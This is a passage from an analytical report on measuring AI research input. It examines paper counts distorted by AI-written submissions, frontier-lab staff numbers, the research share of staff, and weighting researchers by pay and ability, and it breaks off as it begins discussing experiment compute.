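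Patents share this weakness, and Erdil and colleagues note that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents even when research has not changed. The number of AI patents granted worldwide grew at 0.25 a year between 2010 and 2024, three times the rate for papers, and China accounted for 74% of the total in 2024. A worldwide patent series therefore depends heavily on how China's patent system works.

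### AI-written papers and submission caps

All these problems existed before AI systems could write papers. Now that they can, the number of papers may grow much faster than the research behind them. For example, monthly submissions to a preprint server could double in two years largely because authors use AI tools.

Suppose, for illustration, that submissions double in two years, a continuous growth rate of 0.35 or 41% a year, while the research behind them grows by only 8% a year. The number of papers per unit of research would then rise by 31% a year. Using submissions to measure research input would overstate its growth by more than a factor of four and understate the returns to research by the same factor.

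Some of the extra papers may reflect real research. An AI system that runs experiments and finds something new has done research, which a paper count can capture and a count of employees can't. But the same system can also turn one modest result into three papers. The database would show the same number of papers if the system had made three separate findings, so the count no longer distinguishes more research from more writing.

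Counting authors is slightly better than counting papers, since someone who writes five papers instead of one still counts once. But AI tools also help some people publish who otherwise wouldn't have, which adds new authors to the count. The tools may also change the number of papers per author so much that older and newer author counts can't be compared directly.

A preprint server could respond by limiting how many papers each person may submit, but a cap would make the series harder to use and would not restore the old relation between papers and research. With a limit of two papers a month per submitter, five co-authors who took turns submitting could still post ten. If submissions then levelled off, it would be hard to tell whether people were doing less research, sending papers elsewhere or waiting for their next monthly allowance.

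### Which years can still be used

The most recent full year in Stanford HAI's count is 2024, when the number of AI papers rose by 6.3%, slightly less than the average since 2013. That increase shows no sign of a surge in AI-written papers, although the database may still be missing some papers from 2024. For published research as a whole, the safest period to use is therefore 2013 to 2023. The 2024 count is usable as a provisional worldwide total, but not for comparing countries. The four author series from Erdil and colleagues all end by 2022, so they have the older problems of labels and low starting points instead.

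For research that includes the frontier labs, the usable period probably ends around 2022, because company papers become much rarer among the most-cited work after that. Adding papers from 2025 and 2026 to either series would require a correction for AI writing, and nobody has a good one yet. Counting only papers that other researchers cite would filter out some of those that contribute little, but citations take years to accumulate, and AI-written papers add to citation counts too.

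Conference attendance data are available for more recent years. Stanford HAI counts about 101,000 attendees at major AI conferences in 2025, but this number includes people who took part online, who organisers say are hard to count. Attendance at ICML, a large machine learning conference, rose sharply in 2021, probably because it took place online that year.

These limits are most serious for language models. A series that ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, misses the period when the labs expanded most, while disclosing the least about their work. For those years, the labs' headcount is a better guide to their research input than the number of papers they publish.

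## Counting research staff at frontier labs

Frontier labs rarely disclose how many researchers they employ. The public figures are occasional counts of total staff in filings, interviews or news stories. Turning these into a yearly series of researchers requires deciding which figures to trust, working out the date each one refers to, filling in the missing years and estimating what share of staff does research. The last step is the hardest, and it can easily halve the measured growth rate.

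### Where the staff figures come from

Companies are most careful about figures that investors could sue them over, such as those in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, filed on October 26. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing lists roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. These totals cover the whole company, and neither EconoTimes nor Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, separates research staff from other staff.

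For earlier years, most figures come from the press, and they don't always agree. The Information, a technology news site, reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees and OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Fortune (2025) puts Anthropic at around 500 in late 2023. The lower figure is probably right, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 employees in less than a year, according to Contrary Research, an investment research group.

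The disagreement greatly affects growth estimates for single years. If Anthropic had 300 employees at the end of 2023, it grew 3.5-fold that year and 3.1-fold the next. If it had 500, it grew 5.9-fold and then 1.9-fold, which looks like a sudden slowdown in hiring. The average over the two years is 3.3-fold a year either way, because it depends only on the headcounts at the start and end of the period.

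Market research companies offer more regular data. Whitfill and Wu took the headcounts for their four labs from one such company, PitchBook, which had roughly one estimate a year for each lab. These companies don't fully explain their methods, which can include collecting LinkedIn profiles, surveying employers and reading the news. A PitchBook figure that matches a newspaper's may therefore have come from the newspaper.

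Market research estimates of staff numbers also tend to be higher than those in the press. In September 2025, market research data put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees, although Noam Brown, a researcher there, has warned against the higher numbers. According to a later unsigned web article, ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, OpenAI plans to roughly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026. The article is weak evidence, but its figures imply a staff of about 4,000, well below the earlier estimate of 7,400.

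Anyone can also count LinkedIn profiles directly, but the count will include interns, contractors and former employees who never updated their pages, and will leave out people without a profile. Job titles are little help in identifying researchers, because OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". The method works worst for Chinese labs, since LinkedIn closed its service in mainland China in 2023.

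The author list of a model report is closer to a count of researchers. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, for example, lists research and engineering staff separately from data annotation staff and from business and compliance staff, and marks the people who have left. But such a list covers one model, so it can miss people who were working on the next model or on a project that failed. Labs can also change whom they credit, as academics do on their papers.

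### What Epoch AI's database covers

The most convenient public collection is Epoch AI's database of AI companies, announced in *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) and last updated on November 23, 2026. Epoch AI takes its figures from company statements and established news outlets, and avoids proprietary databases so that users can check each number's source. It rates each entry "confident" or "likely", depending on the kind of source and how specific the report was.

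The database is meant to cover full-time, permanent employees, but Epoch AI cautions that companies may measure this differently. For a company with many other businesses, such as Google, it counts the staff of the main AI division. This makes comparisons difficult, because OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside Google DeepMind, and some of Google's AI researchers may also work outside that division.

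Labs also disclose headcount less often than revenue, which leaves gaps in the staff data. To calculate recent revenue per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI assumed that staff had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. A headcount calculated from those ratios therefore reflects that assumption and is not a new observation.

Extrapolation of this kind can still work well. Fortune reported that Anthropic had about 2,300 employees in early December 2025. Someone extending its growth rate since the end of 2024 would have predicted about 5,100 for September 2026, only 4% below the figure in the filing. The prediction would presumably have failed if Anthropic had stopped hiring, which is when a new count would have been most useful.

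### Turning the figures into a yearly series

Anthropic has enough dated figures to show how to build a time series. The table treats "late 2023" as the end of 2023 and uses the lower of the two figures for that date.

| Date | Total staff | Source | Growth since the previous figure, as a yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | The Information | – |
| End of 2023 | 300 | The Information | 3.5 |
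| End of 2024 | 940 | EconoTimes | 3.1 |
| Early December 2025 | 2,300 | Fortune | 2.6 |
| September 30, 2026 | 5,300 | EconoTimes | 2.8 |

The dates of headcount figures need as much care as the numbers. Epoch AI notes that a figure in a news story may have been months old when the story appeared. For example, two stories published a year apart might give 1,000 and 2,000 employees. If the first figure was current but the second was six months old, the lab doubled in six months, a growth rate of fourfold a year instead of twofold. Market research estimates often give only a year, and the month chosen for them can shift a lab's growth rate by as much as 0.4, for example from 2.0-fold to 2.4-fold.

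The best way to fill a gap in headcount data is to assume a constant growth rate between the two nearest figures, which gives about 2,480 Anthropic employees at the end of 2025. A straight line would overstate staff in the middle of the gap.

Research input is a flow, so the series should show how many people worked at the lab over the whole year, not how many were there on December 31. Under steady growth within a year, the average is

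average staff = (staff at end − staff at start) / ln(staff at end / staff at start).

The average headcount for 2025 is (2,480 − 940) / ln(2,480 / 940), or about 1,590 staff-years over the year. The same calculation gives 560 for 2024 and 170 for 2023. The year-end count for 2025 is 56% higher than the average because many people joined late in the year. The average grew 3.3-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 2.8-fold from 2024 to 2025.

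### The newest counts for each lab

Recent totals for the other labs are less reliable than Anthropic's.

| Lab | Total staff | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | September 30, 2026 | Company filing |
| OpenAI | About 4,000 | 2026 | Implied by a reported plan to double to 8,000 |
| Google DeepMind | About 6,700 | September 2025 | Market research and press |
| xAI, Meta's AI division, DeepSeek | Fewer than 2,300 each | September 2025 | Market research and press |

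The table isn't a reliable basis for ranking the labs, because its figures are up to a year apart and Anthropic more than doubled in the ten months before its latest count. The OpenAI figure is also inferred from a hiring target, and OpenAI may have grown substantially since then.

Data on Chinese labs are the weakest part of any series. Whitfill and Wu's data on DeepSeek cover only 2023 and 2024, which gives a single year of growth. Epoch AI left Alibaba out of its database because too little information was available. A company-wide staff total for Alibaba would mostly count people in online shopping, cloud computing or delivery, so one would need a count for the team that builds its models. A combined series for "frontier labs" in practice covers only American and British ones, and it undercounts research staff by an amount that may well be changing.

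### Why the growth rates differ

As of September 2025, staff was growing by an estimated 2.0-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at DeepMind, equivalent to continuous annual rates of 0.69, 0.88 and 0.34. These estimates relied mostly on market research data. Epoch AI's figures from about the same time implied annual growth of 1.7-fold at OpenAI and 3-fold at Anthropic. Analysts who look only at 2023 to 2025 interpret Epoch AI's data as showing two- to threefold growth a year.

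One of these numbers can be checked against Anthropic's filing. The company's staff grew 2.7-fold a year from the end of 2024 to September 2026, a rate between the two earlier estimates. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, and if it meets its reported target of 8,000 at the end of 2026, its staff will have grown slightly more than twofold a year.

Staff growth rates differ between labs partly because of the labs' size and age. Anthropic started in 2021 and had 85 employees two years later, so a few hundred hires multiplied its staff. DeepMind is much older, and its staffing data go back to 2014. The rates also depend on the period measured, because a ten-year rate includes years of slower growth that a rate since 2023 leaves out.

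The labs' combined growth rate should be based on their total staff. According to the market research estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had 16,400 people in total in September 2025. If each lab continued to grow at its own rate for another year, the total would be about 29,700, or 1.8 times as many. This is slower than the growth of either OpenAI or Anthropic, because DeepMind has a large share of the staff and grows slowly. Quoting only OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore overstate how fast frontier lab employment as a whole is growing.

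None of these rates can last very long. If it grew 2.4-fold a year, Anthropic would have around 160,000 employees by mid-2030, not far below the 186,000 Google had in 2025. Calculations that assume steady growth in research input could therefore be wrong, even if the numbers for the last three years are right.

### Mergers, contractors and moves between labs

A lab's headcount can rise without any increase in research. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. If a data series covers DeepMind alone before the merger and the combined group afterwards, it will show Google Brain's existing staff as growth.

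Suppose a lab with 1,500 employees absorbs a sister group with 1,000, and both grow by 20% a year. After four years the combined lab has 5,184 people, so it appears to have grown by 36% a year from its original 1,500. Adding the sister group to the earlier years restores the true rate of 20%. If no count of the sister group exists, the next best option is to calculate growth separately before and after the merger, leaving out the year of the merger. Much of DeepMind's 1.4-fold growth may come from this effect, depending on how each source treated Google Brain.

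xAI has a different problem. It merged with the social media company X in March 2025, so a count of the merged company would include people who keep a social network running and have nothing to do with models.

Contractors can move in and out of a headcount in the same way. Epoch AI tries to count only permanent staff and leave out part-time data contractors, but labs differ in what they buy from suppliers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found 27 openings at xAI for people who produce or label training data, but none specifically for human labelers at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds practice environments for its models and manages outside vendors of them. If a lab with 1,000 employees hired 200 of its contractors to do the same work as before, its headcount would rise by 20%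 and its research input would stay the same.

Moves between labs are a problem only for some uses of the data. Fortune (2025) cites a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. These hires are real additions in a study of Anthropic alone, but they cancel out in a study of the whole field, as long as one adds up the labs' headcounts before calculating growth.

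Averaging the labs' growth rates can show growth when staff have only moved between labs. Suppose 200 people move from a lab with 3,000 employees to one with 1,000. The larger lab shrinks by 6.7% and the smaller one grows by 20%, so the average growth rate is 6.7%, even though the two labs still employ 4,000 people in total. The same happens when founders leave a large lab to start a small one, as Anthropic's did. A series that adds each new lab only once it becomes prominent will also show that lab's existing staff as sudden growth.

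### How much of the staff does research

All the figures so far include recruiters, lawyers and salespeople. This would be harmless if researchers were a constant share of staff. Whitfill and Wu assume that they are, because PitchBook doesn't separate research and engineering from operations and product staff.

The share of lab employees who do research has probably changed. If a lab grows from 1,000 to 4,000 employees in two years while the share who do research falls from 50% to 25%, its total staff doubles every year, but its number of researchers doubles only once, from 500 to 1,000. In continuous rates, staff grows at 0.69 a year and researchers at 0.35, so using total staff to measure research labor would overstate its growth rate by a factor of two. It would also understate the growth of experiment compute per researcher.

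The best public evidence on this shift comes from job postings. Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles at leading labs in early March 2026 and sorted them by function. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had risen from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both companies. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

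These percentages are the research share of job openings, not of staff. Denain and Hutcheson caution that a team with 20 openings could be a large team that is growing or one that doesn't exist yet. One posting may also lead to ten hires or none. Labs may fill research jobs by approaching people directly, in which case postings understate research hiring. A snapshot also gives extra weight to jobs that take a long time to fill, because a role open for six months is twice as likely to appear in it as one open for three.

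But the postings do give some evidence of the direction of change. If researchers make up a smaller share of new hires than of existing staff, their overall share falls, and it falls faster when the company hires faster. Anthropic added about 3,000 people between December 2025 and September 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how many of its earlier 2,300 employees were researchers, so we assume half, or 1,150, and ignore departures.

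| Research share of new hires | Researchers in September 2026 | Share of all staff | Yearly growth of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,650 | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 30% | 2,050 | 39% | 2.0-fold |
| 12% | 1,510 | 28% | 1.4-fold |

The first row uses the constant share that Whitfill and Wu assume, and the last assumes that hiring matched the job postings. The true growth rate is probably between the two. If the starting share were below half, the last two growth rates would be higher, because the new hires would resemble the existing staff more closely.

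The category "research" is also narrower than the group of people who improve the software. Engineers who make training run faster are usually listed under a different heading, even when they belong in the count. But counting every engineer would include too many people. Denain and Hutcheson found that roles helping customers adopt AI had grown from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Many of these roles have titles such as "forward deployed engineer" or "AI success engineer", so a search for the word "engineer" would count some of the fastest-growing sales work as research.

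CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, trained a program that uses job descriptions to identify jobs contributing directly to the technical development of AI systems. The program found about 1.6 million such postings in the United States from January 2010 to February 2026, including 331,445 from 2025. Using a separate set of employee profiles, CSET estimated that 519,000 people in the United States did this kind of work in March 2026.

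The same approach could classify the staff of a single lab, but CSET's definition would need to be narrower. It includes people who deploy AI systems as well as those who design and train them, so it could count some of the engineers who install a finished model for a bank. Profiles with a vague job title and no description of the work would also be hard for the program to classify.

The research share also differs between labs. Denain and Hutcheson note that DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google's existing sales staff handle distribution. A thousand employees at DeepMind probably include more researchers than a thousand at OpenAI, and DeepMind's research share is less likely to have fallen over time. In this respect, DeepMind's headcount may be a better guide to research labor than the faster-growing headcounts of the other two labs, if it is corrected for the merger.

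Data on hiring are improving. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which can show how long each role stays open and how the mix of roles changes. The archive still doesn't give the number of researchers, because a posting can disappear when the lab hires someone or when it gives up looking. But it can narrow the range for new hires, which would also narrow the gap between 1.4-fold and 2.8-fold growth.

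## Weighting researchers by pay and quality

A headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as the person who designed the lab's last model. Total payroll can account for the difference between them if employers pay people in proportion to what they produce. Someone who earns $2 million a year would then produce as much as four people who earn $500,000 each, and would count for four times as much as each of them in the total.

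Pay differs enough within labs for weighting by pay to matter. According to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, DeepMind spent £473 million on staff in 2019, and many of its researchers earned £1 million a year or more. DeepMind had about 1,000 employees, so the average cost per person was roughly £470,000, and a researcher on £1 million would count as about two average employees.

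It is hard to check whether pay tracks research ability, because economists have struggled to estimate the productivity of individual researchers (*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, 2025). Pay is a substitute for that missing measure, but it also depends on things unrelated to ability.

### Effective researchers

The simplest way to use pay is the one in Bloom and colleagues' study of research productivity:

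effective researchers = research spending / annual wage of a skilled worker.

Suppose a lab spends $300 million on research when the skilled wage is $500,000. It has 600 effective researchers, even if it employs only 200 people and spends the other $200 million on computers. If spending rises to $450 million the next year and the wage rises to $600,000, the lab has 750 effective researchers. Its research input has grown by 25%, although its spending has grown by 50%.

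Bloom and colleagues argue that spending also adjusts for talent automatically. If employers hire the best people first, later recruits earn less, so each adds less to total spending.

This argument affects the choice of λ, the exponent in the Jones law that allows for diminishing returns to doing more research at once. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main calculations, partly because their spending measure already weights weaker recruits less. Someone who weights researchers by pay and then also lowers λ to allow for weaker recruits counts the same loss twice. A λ below 1 would still make sense to allow for duplicated work.

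The result depends on which wage goes into the formula. Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. They acknowledge that as more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able. Average income would then rise more slowly than the pay of a graduate of constant ability, and dividing by it would overstate growth in the number of effective researchers. They got similar results when they used GDP per person instead.

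Using a general graduate wage to estimate the number of effective researchers could be much less accurate for AI labs. If AI researchers' pay doubles in a year while graduate pay rises by 4%, a lab that keeps the same staff would appear to have 92% more effective researchers.

Dividing by the average pay of AI researchers themselves doesn't solve the problem either, for a reason that Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, set out. Let L be the number of researchers, Z their total ability, and p the price of one unit of ability:

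1. Payroll is p · Z.
2. Average pay is p · Z / L.
3. Payroll divided by average pay is therefore L.

The calculation just returns the headcount. Calculating Z requires dividing by p, the price of a fixed amount of ability, and finding p from average pay requires already knowing average ability.

### A quality-weighted labor index

The number of effective researchers includes money spent on equipment, so economists who want to measure labor alone often divide the staff into grades and weight each grade by its share of payroll:

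growth of labor = Σ (payroll share of grade × growth in staff of that grade).

The table shows an invented lab with two grades. The growth rates are continuous, and the shares are averages of the first and last year.

| Grade | Staff at start | Staff a year later | Pay at start | Pay a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 100 | 120 | $2 million | $3 million |
| Junior | 400 | 800 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

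Headcount grows by 84%, from 500 to 920, and payroll by 90%, from $400 million to $760 million. In the index, seniors have an average payroll share of 49% and a log growth rate of 0.18, while juniors have 51% and 0.69. Labor therefore has a log growth rate of 0.44, which is an increase of 56%.

The index grows more slowly than headcount because most of the new people are juniors. It also grows more slowly than payroll because the seniors' raise of $1 million each changes only the weights in the index. If nobody had joined or left, the same raise would have increased payroll by 25% and left the index unchanged.

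But the index works only if a grade means the same thing every year. Suppose the lab hires nobody, keeps pay in each grade the same and promotes 50 of its 400 juniors. The index then shows 19% more research labor, although the same people are doing the work. Some of the 50 may have become better researchers, but the index would rise just as much if the lab had promoted them only to keep them from leaving.

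Labs don't publish staff numbers and pay by grade, so outsiders can't calculate the index for any frontier lab. The index is still useful because it specifies what data outsiders would need, and a lab could calculate it from its own records in an afternoon.

### When payroll grows faster than headcount

Outsiders are more likely to know a lab's total payroll and headcount. Suppose payroll triples in a year while headcount doubles, so average pay rises by half. If pay rises because the new hires are better, research labor triples. If it rises because AI researchers have become scarce and employers have to pay more for the same ability, research labor only doubles.

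In continuous rates, payroll grew at 1.10, of which 0.69 came from headcount and 0.41 from average pay. The totals are consistent with any division of the 0.41 between growth in researchers' ability and growth in the price of a given level of ability.

| Change in average ability | Change in the price of the same ability | Growth in research labor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% higher | None | 3-fold |
| 22% higher | 22% higher | 2.4-fold |
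| None | 50% higher | 2-fold |
| 20% lower | 88% higher | 1.6-fold |

The last row matters because research labor can grow more slowly than headcount. A lab that expands quickly in a tight market might hire weaker people and pay them more.

Tracking the same researchers from year to year would narrow the range. If those who worked at the lab in both years also got a 50% raise, most of the increase was probably a rise in price. This comparison somewhat overstates the price rise, because people who stay gain experience and part of their raise reflects better work. Share awards also complicate the comparison, because an employee's income can jump when the company's valuation does.

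### Whether new researchers are less able

The best evidence on how ability changes as research expands covers the whole United States. Ekerdt and Wu found that the number of American researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labor force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by about 49% over the same period. Adjusted for ability, total research labor therefore rose about threefold instead of sixfold, or about 2.0% a year instead of 3.1%. In a newer estimate, which runs to 2021, they put the fall at 52.6%.

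Nobody measured ability directly in 1960, so the estimate relies on a model of who chooses to become a researcher. Its central claim is that the marginal researcher, who only just chooses research over another job, is less able than the average one. People who switched jobs were probably close to that margin, so Ekerdt and Wu compared their earnings with those of people who stayed. Researchers who left research earned less than those who remained. A second survey gave similar results for science and engineering jobs. People who left these jobs earned about 15% less than those who stayed, while people who moved into them earned about 22% more than those who stayed in other work.

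To extend this back to 1960, the model uses the spread of graduates' earnings, which should widen if colleges admit a broader range of people. The spread did widen, but other changes in the economy could also have caused that, and Ekerdt and Wu show that their estimate is very sensitive to this part of the data.

Some independent evidence supports this. Ekerdt and Wu compared aptitude test scores from two long-running surveys of young people that began in 1979 and 1997. People who became scientists or engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey than in the earlier one, while the scores of people in other jobs showed no such change.

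For this reason, Erdil and colleagues warn that dividing spending by wages may not fully correct for differences between researchers. Frontier labs have not necessarily had the same decline in average ability. In the model, nearly all of the decline comes from the expansion of college education, which made a research career possible for many more people. Among people with degrees, the share doing research fell, which slightly raised researchers' average ability. A lab that hires experienced researchers is choosing from people who have already earned a degree and become researchers.

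A growing lab can also hire the best people from elsewhere. Suppose it has 100 researchers with an average ability of 10 and hires another 100. If the recruits average 6, the overall average falls to 8 and research labor grows 1.6-fold. If the lab has become famous enough to attract people who average 12, research labor grows 2.2-fold. The second case could easily apply to a young company that used to lose candidates to Google.

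The reply is weaker for the industry as a whole. When a star researcher moves from DeepMind to Anthropic, average ability rises at Anthropic but falls at DeepMind. Average ability across all the labs would rise only if recruits from universities, finance and other software companies were better than the people the labs already employ. This was plausible when the labs were small and paid little more than other technology companies. It becomes less plausible each time the labs double in size, because they will already have hired many of the strongest willing candidates.

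Ekerdt and Wu also distinguish this effect from duplicated work, which a λ below 1 represents. In their model, average ability falls when researchers become a larger share of the workforce, and it stops falling once that share is constant. Duplication gets worse whenever the number of researchers rises, even if their share stays the same. At the labs, any decline in ability should therefore slow when hiring slows, but duplication would remain a problem.

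### Where the pay data come from

DeepMind is the only frontier lab with a long public record of staff costs, because British companies have to file accounts. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 put staff and related costs at £1,011.9 million. The previous year's accounts cover 2022 and 2023.

| Year | Staff and related costs | Average yearly growth since the previous figure |
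|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £473 million | – |
| 2022 | £594.5 million | 8% |
| 2023 | £826.2 million | 39% |
| 2024 | £1,011.9 million | 22% |

Between 2022 and 2024, staff costs grew by an average of 30% a year, a continuous rate of 0.27. If pay for researchers of the same ability rose by 10% a year, research labor grew by about 19% a year. The 10% is an assumption, and a boom in demand for AI researchers could well have raised pay faster.

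The staff cost figure in these accounts depends partly on how Alphabet divides its costs, because other companies in the group employ DeepMind's workforce and charge DeepMind for it. It includes "related costs" as well as pay. In 2024, DeepMind's administrative expenses fell by 20% because other group companies charged it less, even though staff costs rose by 22%. Calculating effective researchers from total expenses would therefore have made DeepMind's research appear to shrink.

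Combining the accounts with a headcount from another source can give an implausible cost per person. DeepMind had about 6,700 staff in September 2025, according to market research. At the estimated growth rate of 1.4-fold a year, it would have had about 4,500 in mid-2024, which makes its 2024 staff costs £225,000 per person. That is less than half the 2019 figure, even though labs were competing harder than ever for researchers. This is probably because the headcount includes people around the world who came from Google Brain, while the accounts cover a British company with no foreign branches. According to DeepMind, the merger with Google Brain had no effect on the company's operations, so its staff costs may be a better guide to growth across the merger than its headcount.

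Whitfill and Wu assembled the broadest set of pay data for frontier labs. They calculated average pay by dividing total staff spending by headcount, using DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's nonprofit filings for 2016 to 2018. These accounts and filings cover about half of the lab-years in their study. For the rest, they used job postings, news stories, salary websites such as Glassdoor and levels.fyi, a site that compiles US work visa records, and the Chinese recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin.

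Each of these sources has gaps. Visa records cover only foreign workers in the United States and list salary but not share awards. Salary websites rely on employees who choose to report their pay. Job postings give the range an employer is willing to advertise, which may be well below what it pays the candidate it most wants.

For years without financial statements, Whitfill and Wu looked for the salary of a level III researcher. This is a sensible way to measure the price of labor because the pay of a fixed grade, unlike average pay from financial statements, doesn't rise just because a lab hires more senior people. OpenAI's series uses average pay until 2018 and the level III salary afterwards, so part of any change between the two periods may come from the switch.

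They also had to allow for shares and bonuses, so they assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. The percentage doesn't matter if it stays constant, as Whitfill and Wu note, but it does matter where a series switches from data on total pay to data on salary. If salary was really 60% of OpenAI's total pay at the switch, the 40% assumption would create a 50% jump in measured pay.

Salary as a percentage of total pay has probably changed too, since stock becomes a larger part of pay when a company's value rises quickly. If a researcher's salary rises from $200,000 to $220,000 but falls from 40% to 25% of total pay, total pay rises 76%, from $500,000 to $880,000. Assuming a constant 40% would give a rise of only 10%.

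Prospectuses, such as the one Anthropic filed in October 2026, are a useful addition because companies that sell shares to the public must report share-based pay and spending on research and development. Neither figure measures research labor directly, because research spending at an AI company includes large amounts of compute, and share-based pay also goes to sales staff and lawyers.

The timing of share-based pay causes another problem. Under American accounting rules, a company generally values an award on the day it grants it and spreads that cost over the years the employee has to stay. If the shares later rise tenfold, the employee gets ten times as much but the recorded cost doesn't change. Some private companies also grant shares that employees receive only after a public offering. When the offering happens, the company records several years of cost at once, so payroll jumps even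 though research hasn't changed. Spreading that cost over the years employees earned it would remove the jump.

### What the bidding for researchers measures

The competition for AI researchers that began in 2025 is a difficult case for any measure that uses pay. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A competitor's account of offers is much weaker evidence than a record of what Meta paid, but the amount still helps show what would follow if pay at this level measured ability.

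A lab with 1,000 employees who earn an average of $500,000 has a payroll of $500 million. If it hires five more people for $100 million each in the first year, its payroll doubles while its headcount rises by 0.5%. If pay is proportional to ability, those five people do as much research as the other 1,000 combined. Spreading each payment over four years reduces the increase in payroll to 25% a year, but each recruit still counts as 50 average employees.

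A few people may be worth that much, especially if they decide which experiments thousands of chips will run. A researcher who prevents one failed training run could save a lab more than $100 million. But the researcher's value then depends on the size of the computing budget, so the same person would become "more able" every time the lab bought more chips. A measure of labor that rises for this reason counts some of the growth in compute as growth in labor.

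Competition between labs can also make differences in pay much larger than differences in ability. If a lab expects to earn billions by releasing a model first, it may pay $20 million for someone who is only slightly better than a candidate who would accept $2 million. Weighting by pay would treat the first person as ten times as productive. When a lab raises all its employees' pay to stop competitors from hiring them, its payroll rises without any increase in research.

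Part of a researcher's pay may also be for what they know about a rival's methods. An engineer who can explain which approaches another lab tried and abandoned could save a new employer months of work. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers use compute far more efficiently than others, which suggests that this knowledge can be valuable. But most of the gain comes from catching up, which raises the hiring lab's software efficiency, perhaps only once, and may not improve on the most efficient model in the industry.

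Pay records for individual researchers could help separate these explanations:

- If pay reflects ability, highly paid people should go on doing better research than their colleagues for years, including after they change employers.
- If it reflects rivalry, pay should rise for people already working at the labs when a new bidder appears, and fall back when the bidder withdraws.
- If it reflects secrets, people who recently left a leading lab should earn more than equally good researchers from elsewhere, and the difference should shrink as their knowledge becomes outdated.

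No public dataset can support these tests yet. Until one exists, the safest approach is to weight each grade by its relative pay in a year before the bidding started, such as 2023, and keep those weights fixed. Senior researchers would still count for more than junior ones, but a bidding war in 2025 wouldn't change the ratio between them. However, fixed weights would miss a real increase in the value of top researchers.

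### Citations, past contributions and managers' rankings

Several other measures of quality don't use pay. Citations are the easiest to collect, but using them assumes that researchers were able to read the work and cite it in proportion to its usefulness. Ekerdt and Wu used patent citations to check their estimate of declining ability, counting only citations from the first ten years after each patent so that older patents had no advantage. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The gap hardly changed after adjusting for differences between technologies and the number of co-inventors.

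Even so, Ekerdt and Wu caution that lower ability isn't the only possible explanation. Newer inventors may need more years of experience before they do their best work because they have more to learn. Citations also miss unpublished work at frontier labs. A researcher who wrote an influential paper in 2017 continues to collect citations, while someone who has made equally important improvements inside a lab since 2022 may have none.

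One could instead weight people by their past contributions, such as the number of their ideas that later models adopted. This is closer to what matters for software efficiency, but it makes the doubtful assumptions that the credit belongs to the person and that past success predicts future work. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* compared economists who had looked similar when they applied for a PhD. Those who graduated from eight elite schools produced 60–75% more impact-adjusted publications than those from other American schools. If a university can make that much difference to economists, who mostly need a computer and some data, a lab with 100,000 chips could make a larger difference to AI researchers.

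Past success also becomes less informative over time. *Publish or Perish* (2023) examined 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that the quality of scientists' research declines steadily over their careers. The decline is easy to miss because more able scientists keep publishing for longer, which makes older researchers look better as a group. A weight based on a researcher's entire past output would therefore overstate what many senior researchers contribute now, but one that favors younger researchers would not account for their lower average ability.

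Managers can see work that never appears in public, so their rankings may be the best measure of quality inside a lab. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* found that the rankings MIT's economics admissions committee gave PhD applicants predicted their long-run research success remarkably well. Lab managers have more information than an admissions committee, but they may also rank people higher for helping with a product launch or being easy to work with.

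Rankings show which researchers are better, but not by how much. The top-ranked researcher might be 10% better than the next one or ten times better, so converting ranks into weights requires another assumption. A ranking within a single year also can't show whether the whole staff has improved, because it only compares researchers with each other. To measure improvement, managers would have to compare people across years, for example by judging this year's recruits against last year's after the same number of months in the job.

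## Measuring the compute spent on experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so the amount of research they can do depends on how many chips they have as well as on how able they are. Labs rarely disclose how much computing their experiments use. But some total compute bills have become public, and outsiders can estimate what it cost to train a released model. Most estimates of experiment compute therefore start with the whole bill and subtract everything else:

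experiment compute = total compute − compute for serving customers − final training runs.

The first subtraction leaves R&D compute, and the second leaves the compute spent on experiments. R&D compute also includes the inference used to run AI research agents, which should be counted with AI research labor once it is large enough to matter.

### Turning dollars into computation

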